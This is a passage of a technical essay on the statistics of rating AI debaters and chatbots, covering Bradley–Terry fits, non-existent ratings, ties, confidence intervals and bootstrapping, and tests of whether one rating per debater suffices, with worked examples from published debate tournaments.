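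In Khan and colleagues' tournament, every match had the same number of debates, so leaving that number out of the fit did no harm. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 35 of the 40 matches had win rates between 30% and 70%. Four of the five more lopsided matches were between model families, including a Claude 2.1 debater's 86.5% win rate against the weakest GPT-3.5-Turbo. A maximum-likelihood fit would have given these few lopsided matches more influence. The ranking would probably have been the same or nearly so, but the spread of the ratings might have changed a little.

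In a tournament like that of Kenton and colleagues, random draws decide how often each pair meets, so the fit has to account for the number of debates between each pair. Maximum likelihood does this automatically and seems the better default.

### How Chatbot Arena changed its method

Chatbot Arena is the best-known rating project to have moved from running updates to a joint fit. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the site with an Elo leaderboard based on about a week of votes. Seven months later, LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, explained why it was replacing Elo with the Bradley–Terry model.

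The ratings varied considerably from the start. The group tried to tune K so that the ratings would be stable but new models could still climb quickly, and eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and computed Elo scores for each. This gave stable ratings. But the group also used the spread across those runs as its confidence intervals, which were too wide because they included the noise of the running updates.

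LMSYS switched from online Elo to Bradley–Terry because it had every result in one place and because most models, unlike chess players, do not change over time. The same reasons support fitting all of a debate tournament's results at once.

After the switch, the average ratings were very similar and the rankings almost the same. The intervals became narrower, and they were now visibly wider for new models with few votes than for other models. So a joint fit probably won't reorder a leaderboard, but its results don't depend on an arbitrary K or an arbitrary order.

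The weak point of a joint fit is its assumption that models don't change, because companies can update a hosted model without notice. When LMSYS split GPT-4's previously pooled votes between two dated versions, the March 2023 version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS couldn't tell whether the older version was better or the site's users had changed in the meantime. Khan and colleagues ran their cross-play within twelve days in December 2023. The name they recorded for GPT-4-Turbo specified a dated version, but the one for GPT-3.5-Turbo was a general name that can refer to different versions over time. This hardly matters over twelve days, but it would matter to anyone adding a new debater to the same ratings a year later.

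In a later post, Arena extended both methods to players made up of several parts, each of which contributes to the player's strength. Debate researchers could do the same, since a debater such as "Claude 2.1, best-of-16" is a base model plus a selection method. Khan and colleagues instead gave every combination its own rating.

### When no finite rating exists

A debater that wins every debate has no finite rating. Whatever rating we give it, a higher one makes its record more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. A debater that loses every debate has the same problem in the other direction.

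Software won't necessarily report that an unbeaten debater's rating is infinite. Suppose two debaters split their debates evenly and a third beats both every time, with the same number of debates for each pair. If all three start with equal strengths, each pass of Zermelo's method adds exactly 3 to the ratio of the unbeaten debater's strength to that of either opponent. Its lead is 597 points after 10 passes, 991 after 100 and 1,391 after 1,000. A program that stops after a set number of passes prints one of these leads as if it were a measurement. Newman's variant avoids this by sending the unbeaten debater's strength to infinity in a single step.

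The same thing can happen to a group of debaters. If every GPT-4-Turbo debater won every debate against every other model, the fit could rank the debaters within each group, but the gap between the groups would be infinite. If two groups never meet, we can't compare them. Ford's condition, from a 1957 paper, rules out all of these cases. It requires that however we divide the debaters into two groups, each group has won at least one debate against the other. When it holds, the maximum-likelihood ratings are finite and unique.

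Khan and colleagues' tournament passes this test easily. Even in the most one-sided of the 40 matches, the loser won more than 13% of the debates, and the matches connect all 20 debaters. But some of their smaller experiments can't be put on the same scale. For example, they tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo in a separate round-robin, with questions about magazine articles instead of science fiction and Claude 2.0's rating set to zero. Ratings from two tournaments can be compared only if at least one debater took part in both, and even then the judge and the kind of question should be the same.

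Small samples make failures more likely. Over 19 debates, about the number each pair had in Kenton and colleagues' hidden-article tasks, a debater with a true win rate of 90% has a one in seven chance of winning them all. Winning every debate against one opponent is harmless as long as the debater loses to another. Splitting each debater into a correct and an incorrect side makes failures more likely, because a model that always concedes when it has the wrong answer never wins a debate on that side.

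The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a little artificial evidence that pulls the ratings towards each other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) does this by altering the table of wins so that a unique solution always exists. A prior distribution on the strengths is another option, and *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) covers the version of the iterative algorithm that handles such a prior.

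The simplest prior adds half a win to each side of every pairing. With 582 debates and a 55.6% win rate, this changes the lead by less than a tenth of a point. For a debater that won all 50 of its debates against a single opponent, it produces a lead of 802 points, while adding a whole win to each side produces 683. Nothing in the data favours one choice over the other. It would be more honest to report such a rating as a lower bound, or at least to say how much of it comes from the artificial wins. A prior also assigns ratings to two groups that never met, by centring both on the same average. Those ratings look normal but contain no information about the gap between the groups.

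Sometimes it is better to leave a debater unrated. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use graph theory to analyse a set of comparisons even when some of the ratings don't exist. A researcher can then rate the debaters that are comparable and say which ones are not.

### Ties and judge confidence

A debate judge has to choose one of two answers, so outright ties are rare. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges seldom gave invalid responses. But the result is effectively a tie when a judge reads the same transcript in both orders and sides with a different debater each time. Researchers usually count a tie as half a win for each side, as LMSYS does with its voters' ties. When a verdict flips with the order, this exactly matches the averaged win rate, since each debater wins one of the two readings.

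Other models treat a tie as a separate outcome. Hunter describes one by Rao and Kupper, in which a judge estimates the difference between two players with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is below a threshold. In another, by Davidson, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two players' chances of winning, so ties are most common between equally strong players.

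How ties are counted can change ratings a lot. If a debater wins 40% of its debates, loses 20% and ties 40%, counting each tie as half a win gives it a 60% score and a lead of 70 Elo points. Davidson's model gives it a lead of 120 points, because it wins twice as often as it loses. Ratings from a judge that may answer "undecided" are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they handled ties.

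The Bradley–Terry model can be extended with a home-field advantage, a constant that multiplies the home team's strength. In a debate tournament, "home" could be the first position on the page or the second speaking turn. Fitting the constant would remove the average effect of position from the ratings, but swapping the positions is safer because it doesn't assume the effect is the same for every pair.

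Some experiments, such as that of Arnesen and colleagues, use the judge's confidence instead of its verdict. A debate in which the judge is 80% confident in A then counts as 0.8 wins for A and 0.2 for B. Hunter notes that the fitting procedure works just as well on fractional counts. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* describes an equivalent method from machine learning, which finds the strengths whose predicted probabilities are closest to a table of pairwise probabilities.

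Ratings based on a judge's average confidence, rather than its verdicts, also depend on how sure the judge is, so a hesitant judge narrows the gaps between debaters. Suppose a judge sides with A over B in 70% of debates. Verdicts alone give A a lead of 147 points. If the judge is always 95% confident in its choice, its average confidence in A is 68% and the lead is 131. If it is always 60% confident, the average is 54% and the lead is 28, even though the verdicts are the same.

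Khan and colleagues found that their model judges were overconfident and their human judges underconfident, so differences between ratings based on the two groups' confidences would partly reflect how each group states confidence. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in one answer, then chose the other when the order of the answers was swapped. Using confidences can reduce noise if the judge is well calibrated, but with an off-the-shelf judge it is safer to compute ratings from verdicts.

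### The TrueSkill check

Khan and colleagues also computed their ratings with TrueSkill, a Bayesian system that represents each player's skill as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The correlation between the TrueSkill and Elo ratings was 0.998 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 0.997 with Claude 2.1, 0.989 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 0.991 with the three judges pooled. Both methods gave the same rankings. They reported Elo because it was more common among language-model researchers, even though TrueSkill provides its own measure of uncertainty.

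The agreement between the two sets of ratings is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the details of the fitting method and that the optimiser had no serious bugs. But both methods used the same debates and verdicts, and both assume that one skill per debater explains the results. If the judge rewards something other than good arguing, or if some debaters do well only against particular opponents, both sets of ratings will be wrong even though they agree.

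A correlation also ignores scale. TrueSkill could spread the debaters twice as far apart as Elo without changing the correlation, so the correlation can't confirm that a 200-point gap is really 200 points. A high correlation is easy to get when the debaters' ratings vary widely. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, a correlation of 0.989 still allows typical disagreements of about 15 points between the two methods. That is small compared with the distance from GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but several times the 3- or 4-point lead that GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 had over best-of-32 in their head-to-head match.

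## Confidence intervals on ratings and on rating gaps

GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 won 50.5% of its debates against its best-of-32 version, a rating lead of 3 or 4 points. A different set of 291 questions could easily have reversed the result. The confidence interval, which gives the range of leads compatible with the result given this variation between question sets, runs from about 25 points behind to 32 points ahead.

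### The error of a single match

If a debater wins a share p of n independent debates, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). To express this in Elo points, we multiply it by the slope of the curve that converts win rates into leads. The lead is 174 × ln(p/(1 − p)), so the slope is 174/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the two gives

standard error in Elo points ≈ 174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

| Debates | Win rate 50% | Win rate 75% | Win rate 90% |
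|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 104 | 150 |
| 50 | 49 | 57 | 82 |
| 200 | 25 | 28 | 41 |
| 582 | 14 | 17 | 24 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, or roughly ±28 points for an even match of 582 debates and ±176 for one of 15. The figure for 15 debates at a 90% win rate is very rough, because the weaker side would win only one or two of them. Halving the error takes four times as many debates. Khan and colleagues would have needed about 38,000 debates to establish that a 3.5-point lead was real.

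Fitting several matches together reduces the error in a rating gap. In a round-robin of k similar debaters, the direct match between A and B estimates their gap with some variance v. Each of the other k − 2 debaters provides an indirect estimate, which has variance 2v because it involves two matches. Pooling these estimates gives a variance of 2v/k. For the three Claude 2.1 debaters in the previous section, the standard error of a gap falls from 14 points to 12.

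Kenton and colleagues had five debaters and about 51 debates per pair, which gives the rating gap between two debaters a standard error of about 31 points. On the hidden-article tasks, with about 19 debates per pair, the standard error is about 50 points and the 95% interval is nearly ±100, so only large differences in skill would show up reliably. These figures use the usual Elo scale, which divides by 400. Kenton and colleagues divide by 500, so 100 points on their scale equal 80 on the usual one, and the two standard errors are about 38 and 63 points on theirs.

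### Two debates on one question

The formula assumes independent debates, but a match of 582 debates has only 291 questions, each debated twice with the assignments swapped. The judge also read each transcript twice. The published win rates appear to count both readings, because one of them is 50.4%, which is possible with 1,164 verdicts but not with 582 (293 wins would give 50.3% and 294 would give 50.5%). Using n = 1,164 would cut the standard error from 14 points to 10, but a second reading of the same arguments adds little new evidence. Before computing error bars for judge accuracy, Kenton and colleagues averaged the two results for questions they had run in both answer orders.

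Swapping the assignments has the opposite effect, and the formula then overstates the error. Suppose a debater wins 84.9% of its debates when it defends the correct answer and 36.0% when it defends the incorrect one, over 291 questions. Its average win rate is 60.5%, and the formula for 582 independent debates gives a standard error of 0.0203. That figure includes the luck of getting more or fewer correct answers to defend, which the design rules out, since every debater defends exactly 291 of them. Calculating the variance separately for each side gives

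√((0.849 × 0.151 + 0.360 × 0.640) / (4 × 291)) = 0.0176

In Elo points, the standard error falls from about 15 to 13.

Some answers are also easier to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, for example because the story contains a quotation that seems to support them. Both debaters then tend to win once and lose once on that question. A simple way to allow for all of this is to give each question one score: 1 if the debater won both debates, 0.5 if it won one, and 0 if it won neither. The standard error of the win rate is the standard deviation of the 291 scores divided by √291. For two evenly matched debaters, it depends on how often they split a question:

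| Questions on which each debater wins once | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 50% (the two debates are unrelated) | 14 |
| 0% | 20 |

The bottom row would apply if one debater always understood the story better and won from both sides. In Khan and colleagues' tournament the correction is probably small. If the judge picks the correct answer 76% of the time, two equal debaters split about 64% of the questions, which gives a standard error of about 12 points.

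Carro and colleagues reduced each question to a single score before fitting their ratings. Their judge made 580 decisions for each pair of debaters, four on each of 145 questions. If the four decisions on a question always agreed, the standard error of the rating gap between two evenly matched debaters would be 29 points, twice what 580 independent decisions would give.

### The bootstrap

Formulas become awkward when 20 ratings come from 40 overlapping matches. The bootstrap replaces them with repeated refitting:

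1. From the 291 questions, draw 291 at random with replacement. Some questions will appear several times and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Recompute the win rate of every match from the drawn questions, keeping both assignments and both readings of each question together. Use the same draw for all the matches.
3. Refit all the ratings from these win rates.
4. Record every rating, and every gap between ratings that matters.
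5. Repeat about 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded values are the ends of the 95% interval.

Khan and colleagues used 1,000 resamples and Kenton and colleagues used 500. Neither team says what it resampled, which matters more than the number of resamples. Resampling single debates breaks up the pairs and brings back the error from the binomial formula.

Resampling whole matches would be worse, because each of Khan and colleagues' debaters played only four of the 40 matches. In about a quarter of the resamples, at least one debater would have no matches. Their optimiser starts every rating at zero, so it would leave that debater at zero, the same rating as the reference debater.

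Resampling questions measures how much the ratings would change with other questions from the same stories. Khan and colleagues used up to five questions per story, and a debater that misreads a story may lose on all of them. Intervals meant to generalise to new stories should therefore come from resampling whole stories, which will probably make them a little wider. For a design like Kenton and colleagues', with an equal number of debates from each dataset, resampling should be done within each dataset to preserve the mix.

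Kenton and colleagues fitted ratings by likelihood because they found that it worked better than squared error when there were few games. But with small samples, a debater that wins some debates in the real data may win none in a resample, and so have no finite rating. The affected end of the interval then depends on where the software stopped, so it would help to report how many resamples had this problem.

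The bootstrap also holds the tournament schedule fixed. Best-of-16 would have lost its first-round match to best-of-32 in about 40% of resamples, and the Swiss system would then have paired both with different opponents in the second round. Resampling questions does not account for the choice of judge, which can change the ratings considerably.

### The reference debater

Fixing a reference debater's rating at zero makes that rating appear to have no error and moves its error into everyone else's rating. Suppose A and B debate each other 582 times and A wins 58.5%, a lead of 60 points. The reference debater has only debated A, 50 times, and won half. A's rating is 0, with a 95% interval of −96 to 96, and B's is −60, with an interval of −160 to 40. The intervals overlap, but A's lead over B has a standard error of 15 points and is clearly real. Nearly all the uncertainty in both ratings comes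 from the 50 debates with the reference debater, and it cancels when we subtract one rating from the other.

Another option is to make the ratings add up to zero, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does. This spreads the error over all the debaters but doesn't solve the problem. For the three Claude debaters, the standard errors are 0, 12 and 12 points if one of them is the reference, and 7 each if the ratings add up to zero. A reader who treats the ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of 17 points for the gap between the two non-reference debaters in the first case and 10 for the gap between any two in the second, when the correct figure is 12 in both.

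Researchers should therefore publish intervals on the gaps. With a bootstrap, they only need to subtract one rating from the other within each resample and take percentiles of the differences. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, describes the common practice of treating two models as hard to separate when their intervals overlap. That rule is too cautious even when the ratings are independent and have equal standard errors. In that case, the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times the standard error of a single rating, but a gap of 2.8 times is significant at the 5% level.

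We can also put an interval on the gap between the top and bottom of Khan and colleagues' ranking. The two chains of matches worked through earlier gave gaps of 386 and 451 points, with standard errors of 32 and 33. The 65-point difference between these estimates has a standard error of 46, so it could easily be chance. Pooling the two chains gives a gap of 417 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 45. The full fit uses more chains, so its interval should be somewhat narrower.

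### Testing whether the debaters differ at all

Before interpreting a ranking, it is worth checking whether the results are compatible with every debater being equally good. The likelihood-ratio test compares two fits. If all the debaters are equal, each debate is a coin flip, and the log-likelihood of N debates is −N × ln 2. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a higher log-likelihood, ℓ. The test statistic is

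2 × (ℓ + N × ln 2)

If the debaters are equally persuasive and there are many independent debates, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of debaters. For three debaters, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level.

The three Claude 2.1 debaters, with win rates of 55.6%, 58.7% and 63.1%, give a statistic of about 65, so they are certainly not equal. The best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions of GPT-4-Turbo also all played each other, and every win rate was within one percentage point of 50%. Their statistic is 0.2, and equal debaters would produce a larger one about 90% of the time.

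The best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 debaters may still differ in rating, because the test can't detect small differences. The confidence interval for the gain from best-of-8 to best-of-16 runs from about −18 to 28 points. Going from 8 to 32 samples may have helped slightly or not at all, and any ordering of these three debaters is mostly noise.

Using the chi-squared distribution assumes that the debates are independent, which is wrong here for the reasons given above. This makes no practical difference for statistics of 65 or 0.2, but it could for one near the threshold. A permutation test avoids the assumption. For each question in each match, a single coin toss decides whether to swap the two debaters' names in both debates. The ratings are then refitted and the statistic recomputed. Repeating this many times gives a set of shuffled datasets. If the debaters are equal, the swaps don't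 change the distribution of the statistic, so the p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. Kenton and colleagues used permutation tests for differences in judge accuracy between protocols.

### Does a ranking settle after 15 debates?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, estimate that a new debater reaches a "relatively stable ranking after about 15 debates". They rated ten players from 200 randomly paired debates on Chinese competition topics. The players were seven versions of their own system, Agent4Debate, two simpler baselines, and ten experienced human debaters rated as one player. In Agent4Debate, several copies of a model research, plan, write and review each speech. An automatic judge and a panel of three people produced separate rankings.

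They don't describe a test behind the estimate, and the standard errors contradict it. A player with an even record after 15 debates has a rating with a standard error of 90 points, while the final ratings of all ten players span only 80 points. Treating the three verdicts on each debate as independent would reduce that error only to 52 points. After all 200 debates, an average of 40 per player, the gap between two similarly rated players would still have a standard error of about 74 points if each debate counted once.

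Fifteen debates are enough to identify a very weak or very strong player, since an evenly matched player would win 13 or more of them only about once in 270 attempts. In a separate comparison of 20 debates, Agent4Debate running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 87% of the points against the baseline that used the same model. But 15 debates are too few to rank the seven Agent4Debate versions, which are all within 30 rating points of each other on the automatic judge's list.

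A rating that has stopped changing is also weak evidence of accuracy. A player's sixteenth debate is only one-sixteenth of its record, so it can't change the rating much even if the first fifteen were atypical.

Zhang and colleagues' 95% intervals look much narrower than these errors suggest, and they are strangely lopsided. On the automatic judge's list, the top player's interval is +69/−18 around its median. The upper ends for all ten players are between +62 and +69, but two of the lower ends are −530 and −550.

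The most likely explanation is that some bootstrap resamples contained a player that never won. Its rating would then drop until the software stopped, about 550 points down. The ten ratings average close to 1,000, and if the fit keeps that average roughly constant, the other nine players would have to rise by about 61 points each, which is close to their reported upper ends. The human judges' list also fits this explanation. Only one baseline there has a very low lower end (−520), and its upper end is +32, while the others range from +44 to +58, as expected if only the other players' ratings rise when the baseline's drops.

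If this is right, the +69 has little to do with the top player and is another case of the reference problem, in which one badly measured player shifts everyone else's rating. That shift would mostly cancel out in an interval on the gap between two strong players.

The narrow lower ends are harder to explain. The fit may have compressed the scale, because the 87% result implies a lead of 335 points over the Claude baseline, while the ratings from the 200 debates show a gap of only 50. Zhang and colleagues say that the wide intervals don't significantly affect the evaluation. But the −550 lower end belongs to the human player, and the claim that Agent4Debate performs about as well as people depends on that player's rating.

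### Intervals on ranks, and the effect of pairing

A published ranking can also include a range of plausible ranks for each player. Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple procedure for this, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies to a ranking of statistical methods. If n₁ of the n players have confidence intervals entirely above the target player's, and n₂ have intervals entirely below it, the target's rank is between n₁ + 1 and n − n₂. The procedure uses slightly wider intervals for the other players to make this range valid.

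The human player came fourth in Zhang and colleagues' list from human judges, but the same count gives a rank anywhere from first to tenth, since no other player's interval lies entirely above or below the human player's. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because the upper ends of the intervals tend to move together, but a single rank still gives little information.

For chatbot leaderboards, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) computes rank intervals from pairwise data, either by bootstrapping or from the estimated covariance between the models' scores. The covariance accounts for errors that the models share. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those certainly in the top K, those certainly outside it, and those that the data leave unresolved. The unresolved group can be very large. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October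 2026, the plausible ranks of the top model ran from 1 to 29.

When human verdicts are scarce, as they usually are in debate experiments with human judges, verdicts from a model judge can help narrow the intervals. The model judges a large number of cases, and the method corrects its bias using the smaller set that people have also judged. The method also gives the model's verdicts less weight if they predict the human ones poorly. With large samples, the result is never less precise than using the human verdicts alone.

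Sargent and colleagues also address adaptive pairing, where earlier results decide who plays next, as in a Swiss tournament. Standard methods assume that the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed scheme. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each comparison by one over the probability of choosing that pair, so a comparison that had a 10% chance of being chosen counts ten times. This correction doesn't work for a Swiss tournament, because its rules give most pairs no chance of meeting. An experimenter who wants to use it would have to choose some matches at random and record the probabilities.

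If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, adaptive pairing makes some rating gaps less precise but doesn't bias the ratings in large samples. If the model is wrong, the fit gives more weight to the pairs that met most often, so a different schedule could produce a different ranking. Adding debates or questions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't fix this, because the intervals assume that one rating per debater is enough to predict win rates.

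## Testing whether one number per debater is enough

A single rating per debater predicts win rates only if several conditions hold. Win rates must be transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. They must also be additive, a much stronger condition that fixes the size of A's lead over C. If A wins 60% against B and B wins 60% against C, transitivity requires only that A win more than 50% against C, while additivity requires 69%. The debaters' relative skill must also be the same on every question and stay the same for as long as anyone uses the ratings. Khan and colleagues state the assumption about questions explicitly when they call one debater more persuasive than another "assuming debaters perform equally well across all questions".

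### Cycles

Suppose A wins 80% of its debates against B, B wins 80% against C, and C wins 80% against A. If each pair debates equally often, every debater wins half its debates, so all three get the same rating, and the model predicts a 50% win rate for each pairing when the actual split is 80–20.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. They also prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. In the example, each of these log-odds equals a lead of 241 Elo points, so they add up to 723.

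Real programs do form cycles. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example from Go, a version of AlphaGo that used a policy network won all its games against a rival program, Zen. A version that used a value network beat the policy version 70% of the time but lost to Zen 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, giving the policy version a 59% chance against the value version and the value version a 58% chance against Zen.

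Something similar could happen in debate. A debater that quotes the story heavily might beat one that mostly summarises it, but lose to one that is good at exposing misleading quotations. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as hybrids, with a transitive part and a cyclic part, and there is no obvious reason debate would be an exception.

### Transitive results that still break the ratings

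A rating can also rank debaters in the wrong order when there is no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study a game with three players in which A narrowly beats both of the others and B beats C easily. Suppose A wins 55% of its games against each opponent and B wins 95% against C. A is the best player head to head, but if each pair plays 100 games, B wins 140 in total and A wins 110. Maximum likelihood then puts B 77 points above A and predicts that B will win 61% of their games, when it actually wins 45%.

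The same result can occur with a win rate well below 95%. In a round-robin where every pair plays the same number of matches, the ratings follow total wins, so if A wins 55% against both opponents, B is rated above A whenever B wins more than 65% against C. A debater that wins nearly all its debates against weak opponents but slightly fewer than half against strong ones could therefore be rated too high. A Swiss tournament reduces this risk because it mostly pairs debaters of similar strength.

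### Triangles in a real tournament

The simplest test of additivity uses three debaters who have all debated each other. If each Elo lead is computed from its own match, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 won 58.7% against the version with two critiques, a lead of 61 points. The version with two critiques won 54.4% against the single-argument version, a lead of 31. Best-of-4 should therefore lead the single-argument version by 92 points, but it won 59.9% of that match, a lead of 70.

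The miss is 22 points. Each lead has a standard error of about 14.5 points, so the miss, which combines three leads, has a standard error of about 25. A miss of this size would be unremarkable even if the leads added up perfectly.

The 40 published matches contain nine such triangles. The table lists the three debaters in each triangle from strongest to weakest, based on their match results. All the leads come from the published win rates, and the differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

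| Trio | Top over bottom, direct | Sum of the two smaller steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1: best-of-4, two critiques, single argument | 70 | 92 | −22 |
| Claude 2.1: best-of-16, best-of-4, two critiques | 93 | 100 | −7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-16, best-of-32, best-of-8 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-32, best-of-8, best-of-4 with eight critiques | 61 | 57 | +4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo: best-of-8, best-of-4 with eight critiques, sixteen critiques | 60 | 82 | −21 |
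| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-4, best-of-2, single argument | 86 | 114 | −28 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: best-of-8, best-of-4, best-of-2 | 83 | 94 | −12 |
| Claude 1.3, then GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-8 and best-of-4 | 111 | 125 | −13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-4, then Claude 2.1 at best-of-8 and at best-of-4 with eight critiques | 24 | 17 | +7 |

The results contain no cycle of any length in which each debater beats the next. None of the nine differences is much larger than one standard error, but seven are negative, meaning that the direct lead is smaller than the two steps combined.

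Some of those signs are arbitrary because they depend on the order in which we list the debaters. The three GPT-4-Turbo debaters in the third row are practically equal, so we could just as reasonably have listed them as best-of-32, best-of-16, best-of-8, which would turn the −7 into +7. The order is also in doubt in the fourth and last rows. In the remaining six trios it is fairly clear, and all six differences are negative, with an average of −17. Several of these trios share a match, and after allowing for that the average has a standard error of about 12, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

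If the effect is real, one possible cause is that skill doesn't matter on every question. Suppose the correct side always wins on half the questions, whoever defends it. Both debaters then win once on each of those questions, which pulls their averaged win rate towards 50%. Suppose that on the other half A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200. The averaged win rates would be 63% for A against B and for B against C, and 70% for A against C. Converted back to Elo points, the two steps add up to 185 but A's direct lead over C is only 151, even though the leads add exactly on the questions where skill matters.

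The lopsided matches don't support this explanation. The Claude 2.1 debater with sixteen critiques won 86.5% against the single-argument GPT-3.5-Turbo, a lead of 323 points. Adding the leads along three different routes through other debaters gives 247, 290 and 299, all smaller than the direct lead. The same is true of GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32 against GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-8, where the direct lead is 262 points and two indirect routes give 238 and 252. These comparisons overlap and have standard errors of 34 to 39 points each, so they aren't strong evidence either. Overall, the tournament looks additive to within a few tens of points, with no consistent direction to the errors.

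### What a Swiss tournament can't test

In a round-robin among 20 debaters, all three pairs would meet in each of the 1,140 possible trios. In the Swiss tournament, this happened in only nine trios. Seven of them contain versions of a single model, and the other two contain versions of two models. None combines a GPT-4-Turbo, a Claude and a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, which differ much more in style than best-of-4 and best-of-16 versions of the same model do. This schedule would probably have missed any cycle between models.

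Longer loops help a little. Connecting 20 debaters takes 19 matches, so each of the other 21 provides one independent check on additivity, nine from triangles and 12 from longer loops. A single test can use all 21 checks. For each match, it divides the difference between the observed win rate and the win rate the ratings predict by its standard error, then squares the result. If the ratings are adequate, the sum over the 40 matches should be around 21, and a sum above 32.7 is significant at the 5% level. The standard errors have to allow for the paired debates on each question, as in the previous section, or the threshold will be wrong.

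The number of debates per match is less of a problem. If three debaters formed a cycle in which each beat the next only 55% of the time, the Elo gaps around the cycle would sum to 105 points instead of zero, which is about four standard errors at 582 debates per match. With the roughly 51 debates per pair in Kenton and colleagues' tournament, the standard error of that sum would be about 84 points, and the same cycle would be hard to distinguish from noise.

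Three equally good debaters produce a cycle in the raw results by chance a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles. A cycle is strong evidence that one number per debater isn't enough only if the leads around the loop add up to much more than the standard error of that sum.

A Swiss tournament could add a small round-robin between four debaters built on different models, which would take six matches and complete four triangles. That seems a better use of the budget than a fifth Swiss round. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues leave the question of which persuasive styles beat which to later work. The nine triangles above are weak evidence against cycles among versions of one model and almost no evidence about cycles between models.

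### Questions that suit one debater

A debater can be better at some questions than others, so its rating depends on the mix of questions. If A wins 75% against B on questions about a character's motives and 35% on questions about plot details, an equal mix gives A a 55% win rate and a 35-point Elo lead. If only a fifth of the questions are about motives, A wins 43% and trails by 49 points. Each rating is correct for its own mix but doesn't apply to a different set of questions.

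The obvious remedy is to fit separate ratings for each kind of question, as Kenton and colleagues did for tasks with and without a hidden article. Another is to add a question term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j on question q = s_i − s_j + x_q × (b_i − b_j)

where x_q describes the question (say, 1 if it is about motives and 0 otherwise) and b_i is how much that kind of question helps debater i. How hard the question is overall doesn't appear, because both debaters face the same question and anything that affects them equally cancels out.

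These terms need a lot of data. If a 582-debate match splits evenly between two kinds of question, the standard error is about 20 points for the lead on each kind and about 29 for the difference between the two leads. A debater's lead on one kind of question therefore has to be nearly 60 points larger than on the other for a single match to show the difference reliably. It helps to choose the question types before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing the 291 questions will find one that looks significant by chance.

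### Copies in the pool

A debater's rating depends on who else is in the tournament unless win rates are perfectly additive. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an agent it beats.

In the 80–20 cycle, A, B and C have equal ratings when they are the only debaters. Suppose the pool also includes a second copy of B, which draws with the original and has the same results against A and C. A now usually beats two opponents and loses to one, while C usually beats one and loses to two. A's fitted rating is therefore 53 points above that of the two Bs, and C's is 53 points below. These ratings predict that A will win 65% of its debates against C, but C wins 80% of them.

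Debate tournaments include many near-copies, such as the best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 versions of GPT-4-Turbo. If GPT-4-Turbo's style were especially effective against Claude 2.1, adding more Claude versions to the pool would raise GPT-4-Turbo's ratings even though the debaters hadn't changed. The triangles suggest that the effect is small among versions of one model, but they provide little evidence about effects between models.

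Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* as an alternative, which scores each debater by its average result against a mix of opponents that no debater can beat more than half the time. Adding a copy of a debater doesn't change the scores, because the two identical debaters share the weight that one would have had in the mix. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes another method that is unaffected by copies, and notes that Nash averaging is hard to extend to games with more than two players while keeping this property.

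If one debater beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, so every debater's score is its result against that one. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 beat all four of its opponents but never met the other 15 debaters. Nash averaging also produces a single score per debater instead of a forecast for every pair, and those forecasts are the main reason for using Elo.

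### Models with more than one number

Other models keep the forecasts and give each debater extra numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo adds a pair of numbers, c and d, to each player's rating r:

log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + (c_i × d_j − d_i × c_j)

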